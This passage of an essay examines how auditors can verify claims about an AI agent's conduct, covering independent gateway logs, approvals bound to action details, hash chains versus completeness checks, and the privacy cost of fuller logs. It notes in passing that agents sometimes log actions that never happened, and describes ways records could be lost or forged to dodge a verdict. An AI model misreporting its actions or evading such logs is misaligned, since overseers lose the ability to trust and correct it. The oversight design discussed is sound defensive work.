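In State D, an auditor can't infer a violation from the fact that nobody can produce a grant, because the grant may have existed and disappeared with the log. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. This is fair to the firm, but a firm could then avoid a contradicted claim by losing the records for the relevant hour. A buyer can address this by making missing records a separate breach of contract.

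### The argument for three conditions

Zhao argues that a claim like this can't be supported without three kinds of evidence. Zhao imagines two versions of March that leave the same records, one in which every email met the policy and another in which one email did not. An auditor who reads those records must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Each kind of evidence removes one way in which the two versions could leave the same records.

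**An independent record of actions.** An auditor who has only the agent's log can't tell whether the agent sent an email and left it out of the log. A gateway that every email must pass through would record that email. The auditor then compares the two logs, looking for emails missing from either one.

The independent record has to tie each approval to the action's details, which for an email include the recipient and the attachment. If it showed only that someone approved "an email", a reader couldn't tell whether the person approved sending the file to the firm's lawyer or to a journalist.

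**A log's completeness must be checked separately from tampering.** In a hash chain, each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, which makes later edits detectable. But the chain doesn't reveal that an email was never logged. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a log kept outside the harness caught all 28 injected errors, while a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none.

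Zhao's argument depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real company. One is that the agent and its operators may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. Agents do sometimes report things that never happened, and the 28 errors included invented entries. Without this assumption, the arguments against support still hold, because an audited party that can also invent entries is even harder to verify. But the contradiction in State C becomes weaker, because the gateway shows only that someone used a shared account, and the agent's own log is what identifies the agent as the sender. An employee who leaked the document could have added that log entry to shift the blame. Zhao's suggestion for State E, having the gateway record which client sent each email, would also fix this.

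The independent log writers must also be accurate and outside the operator's control. In the email case, the firm's identity team and IT department supply these logs, so a senior manager might be able to influence all three. The auditor can ask the firm to send known test emails and check that the gateway records them correctly. If someone outside the firm regularly received a copy of the log's latest hash, later changes to the log would be harder to hide.

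Another assumption in the model is that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. This is false if a colleague gives the approval from the owner's unlocked computer. Even a complete gateway log covers only emails that pass through the gateway, so the firm should try to send an email that bypasses it and confirm that the attempt fails.

The three conditions are necessary but don't guarantee a correct verdict, and Zhao has not tested the method on real records. The method is still useful for the refund agent because the payments service already keeps a log that the agent doesn't write.

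### The privacy cost of fuller logs

An independent log can also create a second copy of customers' personal data. *KYA* records the full prompts, responses and tool arguments, and estimates 20 to 30 entries for one loan application. At 20 entries per ticket, the refund agent's 2,000 tickets a day would produce more than 14 million entries a year, many of them containing names, addresses or complaints. In the loan example, retention rules keep the identity-document check in the log for six years and the sanctions check for 25.

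OpenAI recommends keeping the details needed to review an action while removing or protecting private content. Zhao similarly wants the second record to contain only the fields the decision rule requires, with limits on access and retention. For a refund, the order number, amount, time and grant are enough, so the payments log can omit the customer's message. If the record stores a hash of an email attachment instead of another copy, the auditor can still confirm that the agent sent the approved file.

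Hashes protect short pieces of data, such as email addresses, less well. Anyone who suspects that a customer received an email can hash that customer's address and look for a match. The company should therefore use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

This approach doesn't work for the refund agent's privacy rule, because no one can tell whether an email disclosed a neighbor's name from a log that omits its text. The company could keep the full text of a random sample of emails for 30 days, let two named people check it, and then delete everything except the result. It could then estimate that month's disclosure rate, but it couldn't investigate a complaint about an email outside the sample or one whose text it had already deleted.
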